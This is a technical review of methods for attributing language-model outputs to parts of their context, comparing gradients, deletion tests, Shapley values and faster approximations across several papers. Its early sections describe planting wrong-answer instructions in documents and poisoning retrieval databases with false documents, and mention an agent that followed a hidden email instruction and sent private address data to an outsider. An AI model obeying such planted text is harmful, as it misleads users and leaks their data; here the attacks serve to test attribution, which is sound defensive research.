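Researchers can plant a text that makes the model write something it otherwise would not, but the wording of a planted text often makes it easy to spot. They can also choose questions for which the prompt contradicts what the model learned in training, so that the response reveals its source, but contradictions are only one of the situations a user cares about. Or they can ask people to mark the sentences that matter, but people judge a sentence by reading it, without observing the model.

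### Planted instructions and false documents

*TracLLM* studies attribution after an attack, when a model has given a wrong answer and someone wants to find the texts that caused it. In one set of tests, the researchers took a long document and inserted, at five random places, an instruction to give a particular wrong answer. They used 100 documents each from MuSiQue (Wikipedia paragraphs), NarrativeQA (stories) and QMSum (meeting transcripts). The documents averaged between 10,600 and 18,400 words, and the researchers cut them into 100-word passages.

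In the other set of tests, the researchers added five false documents for each question to a large database, then retrieved 50 texts for the model to read. Any one of the false documents could generally produce the wrong answer.

Each method returned its five highest-scoring passages. Precision is the share of those five that contained planted text, and recall is the share of all passages with planted text that were among the five. A passage's gradient score was the sum of the L1 norms of its token gradients. The researchers estimated Shapley values from 5 random orderings of the passages in the long documents and 10 orderings of the retrieved texts. The table gives precision, then recall, for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The chance column is a rough estimate of precision from random guessing, based on the number of passages.

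| Test | Chance precision | Gradient norm | Leave-one-out | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in MuSiQue | 0.05 | 0.06 / 0.04 | 0.17 / 0.13 | 0.68 / 0.55 |
| Instructions in NarrativeQA | 0.03 | 0.05 / 0.05 | 0.21 / 0.18 | 0.71 / 0.63 |
| Instructions in QMSum | 0.06 | 0.08 / 0.06 | 0.19 / 0.15 | 0.79 / 0.62 |
| False documents, Natural Questions | 0.10 | 0.11 / 0.11 | 0.24 / 0.24 | 0.82 / 0.82 |
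| False documents, HotpotQA | 0.10 | 0.33 / 0.33 | 0.27 / 0.27 | 0.75 / 0.75 |
| False documents, MS-MARCO | 0.10 | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.34 / 0.34 | 0.71 / 0.72 |

On Llama, the gradient norm was close to chance in every test except HotpotQA. Leave-one-out was clearly better than chance but missed most of the planted text, as expected when four other copies remain after each deletion. Shapley values did much better because they also measure a passage's effect when few or none of the other copies are present. With 20 orderings, their precision on MuSiQue rose to 0.95, but each response took about 31 minutes to analyze, compared with 9 seconds for the gradient.

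Other models gave a different picture. This table shows precision on the planted instructions, with the gradient norm first and leave-one-out second:

| Model | MuSiQue | NarrativeQA | QMSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2-7B | 0.12 / 0.25 | 0.10 / 0.27 | 0.08 / 0.36 |
| GLM-4-9B | 0.42 / 0.24 | 0.32 / 0.29 | 0.36 / 0.31 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.26 / 0.19 | 0.26 / 0.17 | 0.10 / 0.15 |

On GLM-4-9B, the gradient norm performed better than leave-one-out on all three datasets, and on MuSiQue it took 6 seconds per response, compared with 373 for leave-one-out. It performed much worse than Shapley values, which had a precision of 0.67 on MuSiQue.

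A gradient norm therefore sometimes finds repeated passages, which single deletions miss. This may be because the norm also responds to changes other than fading or deletion, such as a shift in one copy toward a different answer. That doesn't explain why the norm found the copies on GLM but not on Llama.

### Are the gradients noisy?

*TracLLM* suggests that the gradient method does badly because each token's gradient becomes noisy in a long context. A gradient contains no random error apart from rounding, so "noisy" must mean that the gradient varies sharply with details of the text that don't matter to the response.

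The researchers suspect this but do not test it, and their results fit it poorly. GLM-4-9B read the same long MuSiQue documents as Llama, but its gradient norm had a precision of 0.42 instead of 0.06, so length alone can't explain the difference. Computing the gradient took under 2 seconds for the sets of 50 retrieved texts and 7 to 11 seconds for the long documents, so the sets were probably much shorter. Llama's gradient norm was still no better than chance on Natural Questions.

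The errors could instead come from the rule for combining token scores. A planted instruction may fill only part of a 100-word passage, and the sum of L1 norms also includes background saliency from the other words. If a few tokens in the instruction stand out, ranking passages by their highest token score or by their number of tokens in the top 5% might find a passage that the sum misses. In the tests with false documents, length bias could also rank a long genuine text above a short false one.

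Both explanations are easy to test. Combining the same gradients in several ways would show how much summing them contributes to the failures. Shortening the documents around the planted text would show whether precision improves.

### A planted text can be too easy to find

One clear strength of planted instructions is that they did cause the wrong answers. With three in each MuSiQue document, the attack succeeded 77% of the time, compared with 0% when nothing was planted. Removing the five passages that the TracLLM method ranked highest cut the success rate to 3%.

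The false documents are less certain to be responsible for the model's answers. On HotpotQA, the model gave the attacker's answer to 68% of questions when the database contained three false documents, and to 17% when it contained none. So in some of the successful attacks, the model might have given the same wrong answer without them.

A more serious problem is that a method can find planted text without measuring anything about the model. The researchers compared the embedding of the response with the embedding of each passage, which requires no access to the model that wrote the response. On MuSiQue, this method had a precision of 0.72 and a recall of 0.61, far above the gradient norm and leave-one-out on Llama. It probably works because the planted instruction contains the wrong answer word for word. A high score on this test is therefore weak evidence that a method identifies the passages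 the model used.

Which method does best also depends on the number and type of planted texts. Scoring each passage by the probability of the response when that passage is the whole context had a precision of 0.94 on MuSiQue, because each planted instruction works by itself. The researchers then planted two texts that worked only together. One gave a fictional person's favorite phrase, and the other was an instruction to output that phrase. With GPT-4o-mini, scoring each passage by itself found 14% of the planted passages, while TracLLM found 95%.

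Leave-one-out should do well on such a pair, since removing either text breaks the attack, but this comparison included neither leave-one-out nor the gradient norm. The comparison with one or three copies of an instruction also omitted both. Testing them with a single copy would be especially useful, because redundancy couldn't explain a poor result from leave-one-out. If the gradient norm still scored near chance on Llama, redundancy couldn't be its main problem.

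### Answers that reveal their source

*Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (Sun, Atanasova and colleagues, 2026) uses passages that contradict the model's own answer to find out where an answer came from. In one example, a question asks where the Welsh football club Newport County has its headquarters. The model's own answer is Newport, but a passage in the prompt says Ankara. If the model answers "Ankara", it must have used the passage.

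The researchers first asked each model the question without any context, then kept only passages that contradicted its answer. Each prompt contained one such passage, two that named different cities, or one along with a passage about an unrelated subject. They tested five models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on four datasets. For each type of prompt, they used up to 2,000 examples from each of the two datasets with short passages and up to 1,000 from each of the two with long passages.

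One study compared integrated gradients with two attention-based methods and an ablation method that replaces one token at a time with padding. It did not test gradient norms or gradient times input, so its negative conclusion about gradient-based methods in general is broader than its evidence supports. It also ranked individual tokens rather than summing their scores over passages.

Sun and colleagues tested whether the scores reveal if the model used the passage or its memory. They measured how much the five highest token scores in the passage reduced uncertainty about the source, where 100% would mean that the scores always identified it. With one contradicting passage, ablation typically removed about 20% of the uncertainty and IG about 9%. Ablation's results varied widely between models and datasets, so even the better method does not reliably identify the source.

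Another test measured how highly each method ranked the answer itself, such as the word "Ankara" in the passage. It used the mean reciprocal rank, which averages 1 divided by the token's rank, so a token in first place counts as 1 and a token in fourth place as 0.25. The order was reversed on this test, with a median of 0.310 for IG and 0.175 for ablation. Ablation did especially badly on long passages. One possible reason is that a model can sometimes infer the answer from the rest of the passage. In the Newport County example, "Ankara" is followed by "Turkey", so a model might still guess the city after padding has replaced its name.

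The two results are compatible because a method can find the answer token just by ranking the tokens within one prompt, but it can show whether the model used the passage only if its scores differ between prompts where the model did and prompts where it didn't. Sun and colleagues rescaled the IG and ablation scores in each prompt so that their absolute values added up to 1. This removed the overall size of the scores, which might have helped to separate the two groups of prompts.

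IG's settings may also have put it at a disadvantage. The researchers used padding as the reference input and only 10 points on the path, half the minimum that Sundararajan and colleagues usually found sufficient. More points and a different reference might improve IG's scores, but the researchers did not vary either.

When the prompt contained two long passages, both methods tended to favor the second, which was closer to the question, even when the model had taken its answer from the first. Swapping the passages did not remove this bias. The attention methods were biased toward the first passage. Sun and colleagues could not tell how much of this came from the models and how much from the methods.

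They also examined 50 failures from each dataset, in which the model copied its answer from the passage but none of the five highest-scoring tokens was the answer. In about half of the failures on ConflictQA, which has long passages, the highlighted tokens included names or descriptions near the answer. Such a miss may not affect a passage's total score, because the neighboring words belong to the same passage. But in about half of the failures on World Capital, which has short passages, the methods highlighted the question, and summing scores over the passage would not recover what was assigned to the question.

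### What a deletion test would have missed

Sun and colleagues also ran an ordinary ablation test on two of the models and two of the datasets. They masked the tokens that each method ranked highest and measured the fall in the answer's log-probability. IG and token ablation were within 4% of each other in all eight comparisons, which covered prompts with one passage and prompts with two.

When the source was known, ablation was better at showing whether the model had used the passage, and IG was better at locating the answer. The masking results alone would suggest that the methods were almost interchangeable. Masking the top tokens measures how much the response depends on them together, but it doesn't test whether the scores would differ if the model had answered from memory.

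Tests that use contradictory passages don't measure how well a method works when the passage matches what the model learned in training, which is common when a search system retrieves accurate documents. An answer from memory also doesn't prove that the passage had no effect. A passage that gives a false location for Newport County could still make "Newport" more likely by repeating the club's name. A high score for that passage would then be correct, but the test would count it as a mistake.

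### Sentences marked by people

Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, compared attribution methods on the decisions of AI agents, systems that use a language model to carry out tasks with tools and stored memories. They used eight cases, all generated by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. In one, an agent opened an email containing a hidden instruction and sent private address data to an outsider.

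To find the influential steps in each agent's history, the researchers revealed the history one step at a time and recorded how much each step raised the log-probability of the final action. They then ranked the sentences within the influential steps using leave-one-out, ContextCite or gradient saliency. Five people independently marked the sentences most likely to have contributed to the action, and only sentences that all five marked counted as correct.

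A method scored a hit if at least one correct sentence was among its top-ranked sentences. Leave-one-out and ContextCite each had a hit rate of 0.8125 for the top sentence and 0.9375 for the top three. Gradient saliency had a perfect hit rate for the top three on the cases it completed, but it ran out of memory on some of the long ones. The extra memory needed for a backward pass can therefore limit its use in practice. The unfinished cases may also have been the hardest, so the perfect hit rate doesn't show that saliency was better than the other two methods.

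The method that Qian and colleagues recommend had the highest hit rate for the top sentence, 0.9375. It adds the fall in log-probability when a sentence is removed to the log-probability with that sentence alone, minus the log-probability with the full context. The full-context terms cancel, so for an action a and a sentence s, the score is

$$\log p(a \mid s \text{ alone}) - \log p(a \mid \text{context without } s)$$

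A repeated sentence can still score highly because it may be enough by itself. This is a sensible way to handle redundancy, but the advantage over leave-one-out is only 0.125, equivalent to one case in eight.

The test was also fairly easy. A single correct sentence was enough for a hit, and requiring five people to agree probably left only the obvious sentences. The methods searched only within steps the researchers had already identified as influential. These results are therefore weak evidence of how well the methods would find one important passage in a long prompt.

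HotpotQA provides a larger set of human judgments, because annotators marked the sentences that support each answer. Liu and colleagues found that their shortcuts for computing deletion effects matched these sentences better than they matched the large model's exact deletion effects. The shortcuts could run 300 times faster with a 10% drop in mean average precision. This supports using approximate deletion to find evidence, but it doesn't settle how gradients compare, because the paper's main text doesn't report how well the gradient norm agrees with the human marks.

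### What the marks leave out

Human marks are a form of corroborative attribution, so they don't depend on the model that wrote the response. Some of Liu and colleagues' shortcuts use a small model in place of a large one, and the small model's attributions could match the human marks but be wrong about what the large model relied on.

If a HotpotQA question needs two facts, annotators mark both supporting sentences, even if the model already knows one of the facts. If the model ignores the sentence it doesn't need, a method that correctly gives that sentence a low score would be penalized.

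People can also miss a text that misled the model. One of Qian and colleagues' agents wrongly answered Belarus when it had to find the country of origin of an article in an unknown language. Its search results included an article about Belarus, which the attribution method ranked highly. The shared word makes that article a plausible cause, but some misleading texts share no word with the answer, which leaves annotators little evidence for identifying them.

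## Cheaper ablation and gradients with higher-order corrections

The main reason to compute a gradient instead of deleting passages is cost. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, timed forward and backward passes on Llama-3.1-8B, and by their figures a backward pass takes at most about four times as long as a forward pass. Counting it as four gives these totals, in forward passes:

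| Method | Passes needed | 41 passages | 872 passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | n + 1 forward | 42 | 873 |
| Gradient | 1 forward, 1 backward | 5 | 5 |
| Integrated gradients (IG) with 50 points | 50 forward, 50 backward | 250 | 250 |

IG therefore saves time over leave-one-out only in prompts with more than about 250 passages. Leave-one-out needs more compute on longer prompts because it runs more passes and each pass covers more text. If all passages have the same length, total compute grows roughly with the square of their number.

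The gradient takes more memory. During a forward pass, software can discard each layer's intermediate values once the next layer has used them, but a backward pass needs them again. In Llama-3.1-8B, storing one vector per token per layer takes about 2 GB for a prompt of 8,192 tokens, and each layer produces many such vectors. Software can save memory by discarding some values and recomputing them later. This adds at most about one forward pass of computation.

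### Making deletion cheaper

AttriBoT, the set of shortcuts by Liu and colleagues, reduces the cost of leave-one-out in three ways.

Caching attention keys and values makes ablation faster. A language model processes text from left to right, so deleting a passage doesn't change the keys and values of anything before it. The software can store those from the full prompt and recompute only what comes after the deleted passage. On average that is half of the text, so caching should double the speed. Liu and colleagues measured a speedup of about 1.6 times, with the same scores apart from rounding.

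Another shortcut is to delete groups of passages first. In a document of ten paragraphs with five sentences each, one can delete each paragraph in turn, keep the two with the largest effects, and then delete their ten sentences one at a time from a prompt that contains only those two paragraphs. This processes 540 sentences instead of 2,450, so it is about 4.5 times faster. It relies on sentence effects within a paragraph being nearly additive, as described earlier.

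The largest savings come from computing the deletion effects on a smaller model. The large model writes the response, and the smaller one measures how much less probable that response becomes after each deletion. On HotpotQA, the sentence scores of Llama 3.1 70B correlated at 0.94 with those of an 8B model from the same family and at 0.88 with those of a 1B model. Smaller models from other families were somewhat less accurate.

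For a prompt of 41 sentences, 42 passes through the 8B model take about as much computation as five through the 70B model, which is the amount needed for one gradient. The same number of passes through the 1B model takes less computation than one forward pass through the 70B model. This helps explain why gradient norms never beat AttriBoT at equal compute.

Together, the shortcuts made scoring more than 300 times faster than exact leave-one-out. Scoring then took about a thirtieth of the time the large model took to write the response.

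Shortcuts that discard text can change what the remaining scores mean. Suppose the two meeting reminders are in different paragraphs and only A's paragraph is kept. A's deletion effect then rises from 0.054 to 1.526, because B is no longer there to supply the day. Discarding both paragraphs is acceptable for someone who wants leave-one-out scores, since both reminders have small ones, but not for someone looking for everything that gave the model the day.

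### Reusing earlier ablations

AT2, the method in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, does its ablations in advance. It is based on the assumption that some attention heads indicate which text the model is using much better than others do. In one of the paper's examples, a model states the lengths of a football kicker's three field goals. One head attends mostly to those numbers in the context, while two others attend to apparently unrelated words.

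AT2 gives each head a fixed coefficient and scores a passage by

$$\text{score}_i = \sum_h \theta_h\, a_{h,i}$$

where a_{h,i} is the total attention that head h gives to the passage's tokens, averaged over the tokens of the response, and θₕ is the head's coefficient. To learn the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues took 2,000 training examples and removed random halves of each context 32 times. They then chose the coefficients whose summed scores correlated best with the log-odds of the response.

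That training takes about 64,000 forward passes, as many as exact leave-one-out would take on roughly 1,500 prompts of 41 sentences each. Afterwards, scoring a new prompt requires only its attention weights. Even if the software has to recompute them, AT2 takes less than half the time of a forward pass and an eighth of the time of a backward pass.

AT2 consistently did better than the L1 gradient norm on Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, both in tests that deleted the top five passages and in tests that deleted random subsets. It performed about as well as ContextCite, which fits a new formula to many ablations of each prompt. Coefficients learned from a general set of instructions worked nearly as well as those learned from the task itself. AT2 is a better choice than a gradient norm for attributing thousands of responses from one model.

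It is less suitable for estimating the effect of deleting a single passage. The coefficients come from prompts with about half of the context missing, and a passage's score depends only on the attention it receives. If the useful heads attend to both meeting reminders, both will score highly, even though deleting either one has little effect.

Pan, Murugesan and colleagues (2025), in *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization*, reduce the number of model calls by using earlier results to choose each ablation. Their method maintains an estimate of each passage's contribution and the uncertainty of that estimate. In each round, it samples a contribution for each passage based on these estimates, runs the model on the passages with positive samples, and updates the estimates.

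With 40 calls to Llama-3.1-8B on HotpotQA, deleting the sentence the method ranked highest lowered the log-probability by 0.521, compared with 0.475 for an estimate of Shapley values and 0.429 for ContextCite. On news summaries, the method and the Shapley estimate were nearly tied. But HotpotQA prompts average about 41 sentences, so 40 calls are almost enough to run exact leave-one-out. By definition, exact leave-one-out finds the single sentence whose deletion causes the largest drop, but the comparison did not include it. The method should be more useful for prompts with hundreds of passages, or for finding sets of passages that matter together.

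### What each additional order recovers

One can also estimate the effect of deleting a passage by adding higher-order Taylor terms to the gradient. Liaw and colleagues estimate these terms for all passages together by scaling down the attention each passage receives.

A single attention head shows how much the additional terms can help. If a passage receives a share w of the head's attention, and the other attention scores and the copied content stay fixed, the first N orders recover a fraction 1 − wᴺ of the change in the head's output. The last column of the table is for the near-certain answer discussed earlier, where a passage raises the log-odds from −2 to 8 and deleting it lowers the log-probability by 2.13:

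| Orders included | Share of 10% | Share of 50% | Share of 90% | Near-certain answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 50% | 10% | 0.2% |
| 1–2 | 99% | 75% | 19% | 0.9% |
| 1–3 | 99.9% | 88% | 27% | 3.6% |
| 1–4 | 99.99% | 94% | 34% | 10% |

The second-order term removes most of the error for a passage with a modest share of the attention. But four orders still miss 90% of the effect for the near-certain answer, and the series never converges to the right value because the change in log-odds is too large. Switching the target to log-odds therefore works better than adding higher orders, since the gradient alone is then exact in this example.

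### The stability condition

The guarantee in Liaw and colleagues' paper depends on the Taylor coefficients shrinking quickly. If T⁽ʳ⁾ is the array of all coefficients of order r, including those that mix different passages, the condition is

$$\|T^{(r)}\|_F \le \frac{\alpha(B)}{B^r}$$

for every order r and every positive B, where the left side is the square root of the sum of the squared coefficients. The function α may be infinite for some values of B, but the main theorem needs α(4) to be finite. Each additional order then reduces the bound on the error from cutting off the series by a factor of four. The bound is 0.083 × α(4) with one order and 0.0013 × α(4) with four.

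The condition can fail for the passages a user most wants to find. In the single-head example, α(4) is finite only if the passage receives at most a quarter of the attention. The condition also fails for the near-certain answer. The theorem formally covers only networks built from additions and multiplications, so functions such as softmax must first be replaced by polynomials. α(4) is always finite for a polynomial, but it can be so large that the guarantee is useless.

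### Estimating the terms from random directions

For 100 passages, there are 10,000 second-order coefficients and 100 million fourth-order ones. The deletion effects depend on only 100 coefficients of each order, one per passage, but ordinary differentiation has no cheap way to pick those out. Liaw and colleagues estimate them by random sketching:

1. Compute the gradient for the full prompt, which gives the first-order terms exactly.
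2. Draw a random number for each passage and treat the numbers as a direction in which to change all the weights together.
3. Differentiate the backward pass along that direction. For every passage, this gives a randomly weighted sum of its coefficients at each order.
4. Multiply each passage's result by the appropriate power of its own random number. The contributions from other passages then average out to zero over many directions.
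5. Average the results after discarding the most extreme ones, and use their spread to estimate how noisy each passage's score is.
6. Delete the passages with the noisiest scores one at a time, and use the exact effects for those.

In the meeting example, the noise comes from the strong interaction between A and B. Under the multilinear formula given earlier, A has no second derivative of its own, so its second-order term should be 0. But if the random numbers are +1 or −1, the interaction makes each sketch estimate this term as either +0.736 or −0.736. Averaging eight sketches leaves a typical error of 0.26, almost five times A's deletion effect of 0.054. The gradient alone is exact here, so the correction makes the estimate worse unless step 6 catches A and B. The actual method uses complex random numbers, which work at every order, but the noise has the same source.

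Interactions between passages make the effect of a single deletion harder to estimate by sketching, even though they don't change the effect itself. This is why the stability condition also limits the mixed coefficients. The condition bounds the total noise over all passages, so only a limited number can have very noisy scores, and the method can measure those by actually deleting them.

### How many model calls sketching takes

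With a fixed chance of failure, the number of model calls needed to estimate every deletion effect to within ε × α(4) is at most proportional to

$$\min\left\{n,\ \frac{\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}}{\varepsilon}\right\}$$

The second expression does not contain n, so for a given accuracy, the number of calls stops growing once a prompt has enough passages. A simpler sketch differentiates the forward pass instead of the backward pass. Ignoring smaller factors, the number of calls it needs is proportional to log(n)/ε².

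Liaw and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound. In the worst case, any method that accesses the model only through such calls needs at least a constant multiple of this number, even for functions with no terms above second order. The bound doesn't apply to methods that use the network's internal structure, as AttriBoT's caching does.

These results describe growth rates, and the constants are large. With the values used in the proof, an ε of 0.01 and a 1% chance of failure require more than 110,000 calls, so exact deletion would take less computation for any prompt with fewer passages than that. The proof isn't meant to give practical settings, and far fewer calls might be enough. Each call also takes more computation than a forward pass, because it differentiates the backward pass several times.

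The experiment on twelve news items doesn't settle the practical question. Liaw and colleagues measured the exact effect of deleting the seventh item, which contained the answer, then kept it in the prompt while they sketched the other eleven. They ran 128 trials of eight sketches each and used up to four orders.

The estimated size of the coefficients for these eleven items fell with each order from the first to the fourth, which is consistent with stability but can't establish it for all orders. With the same number of sketches, differentiating the backward pass gave less variable estimates than the simpler method. The method's noise estimate stayed above the actual spread for the four items plotted. The paper compares one to four orders with direct evaluations only in charts, so it gives no number for how much each order reduced the error.

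The eleven sketched items were irrelevant to the question, and the method never had to estimate the one large effect. A more demanding test would use a prompt with several important passages, including some redundant ones. Liaw and colleagues note that deleting all twelve items may have been faster.

### Second derivatives in HETA

HETA, by Pramanik and colleagues, also uses second derivatives, but not to correct a gradient. It scores a prompt token's influence on one response token by

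$$\text{score}_i = M_i\,(\beta S_i + \gamma I_i)$$

Mᵢ measures how much attention-weighted content can flow from token i to the response token through the layers. Sᵢ is the average size of the change in the gradient at token i when the token's embedding moves in a random direction. Extra differentiation passes can compute this without building the full matrix of second derivatives. Iᵢ is the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without token i masked. The weights β and γ both default to 0.5.

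The formula has no first-order term. A Taylor correction would add a signed amount to the gradient, but Sᵢ is never negative and measures only how strongly the output curves. Where the output is linear, Sᵢ is 0 and the score comes entirely from masking. HETA is therefore partly an ablation method, and its scores don't estimate a fall in log-probability.

Iᵢ also takes a lot of compute because each token needs a separate run. A HotpotQA prompt of 1,249 tokens needs more than 1,200 masked runs for one response token, whereas deleting the prompt's 41 sentences one at a time takes 42 runs for the whole response.

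HETA's reported results are very strong on some measures and close to other methods' results on others. On GPT-J 6B with a dataset of long-distance word relations, HETA scored 10.3 on Soft-NC, which measures how much the output changes when the input is disturbed according to the attribution scores. IG scored 1.87 and ContextCite 1.42. In an ordinary deletion test on the same model and data, HETA scored 0.60, against 0.59 for the next-best method and 0.52 for IG.

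The second derivatives contributed least of the three components. Across four models, the full method scored 0.81 on a test of how well it finds the words that support an answer. Without second derivatives the score fell to 0.72, without masking to 0.69, and without the attention term to 0.64. The order was the same on four other tests of influence and usefulness.

Some of the paper's figures are hard to reconcile. One measure is the share of the total score that falls on relevant text minus the share that falls on irrelevant text. It cannot exceed 1 for nonnegative scores, but HETA's results range from 4.25 to 5.10. The paper also reports the same runtime, 455 seconds for 1,000 examples, at both 512 and 1,024 tokens. Masking every token separately on GPT-J would take at least 5,000 seconds for 1,000 examples of 512 tokens, even with cached prefixes and the graphics card used running at its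 maximum speed. Until someone reproduces the results, HETA is weak evidence that second derivatives improve attribution.

### Using the gradient to choose what to delete

Even if a gradient estimates deletion effects inaccurately, it can still be useful for choosing which passages to delete. One gradient is enough to rank all the passages, and the top k can then be deleted one at a time to measure their actual effects. For the article of 872 sentences, a gradient and 30 deletions take about as long as 35 forward passes, compared with 873 for full leave-one-out ablation. Liaw and colleagues did this with k = 1 when they measured the exact effect of deleting the seventh news item.

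The deletions correct any errors in the scores of the passages they cover, but not in the scores of passages that the gradient ranked too low to be tested. In the earlier example of a two-token response, passage A supplies a date that the model gives with near certainty, and passage C influences a word of phrasing. The gradient scores are 0.003 for A and 0.30 for C, while the deletion effects are 2.13 for A and 0.33 for C. If only one passage is tested, it will be C, and the larger effect of A will go unmeasured.

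The gradient can also rank a passage too low if it acts mainly by directing attention elsewhere or if its words repeat each other. Ranking by per-token log-odds corrects for unequal confidence among response tokens, but not for these two problems. Another option is to test the top passages from two rankings, such as a gradient norm and the signed sum, since the norm can find passages whose signed scores cancel.

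This kind of screening should be judged by recall, the fraction of passages with large deletion effects that the method ranks in its top k. Correlation is unsuitable because most passages have deletion effects close to zero, and their order among themselves doesn't matter. A method could rank hundreds of them well and still miss the one passage with a large effect.

Liu and colleagues measured the recall of small models used to screen sentences for larger ones. On HotpotQA, the ten sentences that Llama 8B ranked highest included 85% of those whose deletion had an unusually large effect on Llama 70B. Liu and colleagues did not report recall for gradient norms, so it is unclear whether a gradient would do as well.

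The choice between the two screens also depends on prompt length. With cached prefixes, deleting each of 41 sentences in turn on the 8B model takes about as much compute as 2.5 forward passes through the 70B model, half as much as a gradient. For 872 sentences, it takes about as much as 50 forward passes, ten times as much as a gradient. Gradient screening therefore makes most sense for very long prompts, if there is enough memory, and for models with no smaller model in the same family.

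To choose k, one can compute every deletion effect on a sample of typical prompts and see how far down the gradient ranking the large effects appear. The sample should include confident answers and long responses, where saturation is most likely to hide an important passage. One can also check a single prompt quickly by deleting all the untested passages together. If the log-probability falls sharply, the screen has missed either one important passage or several that can replace each other. Splitting the untested passages in half and repeating the deletion can then help locate what was missed.
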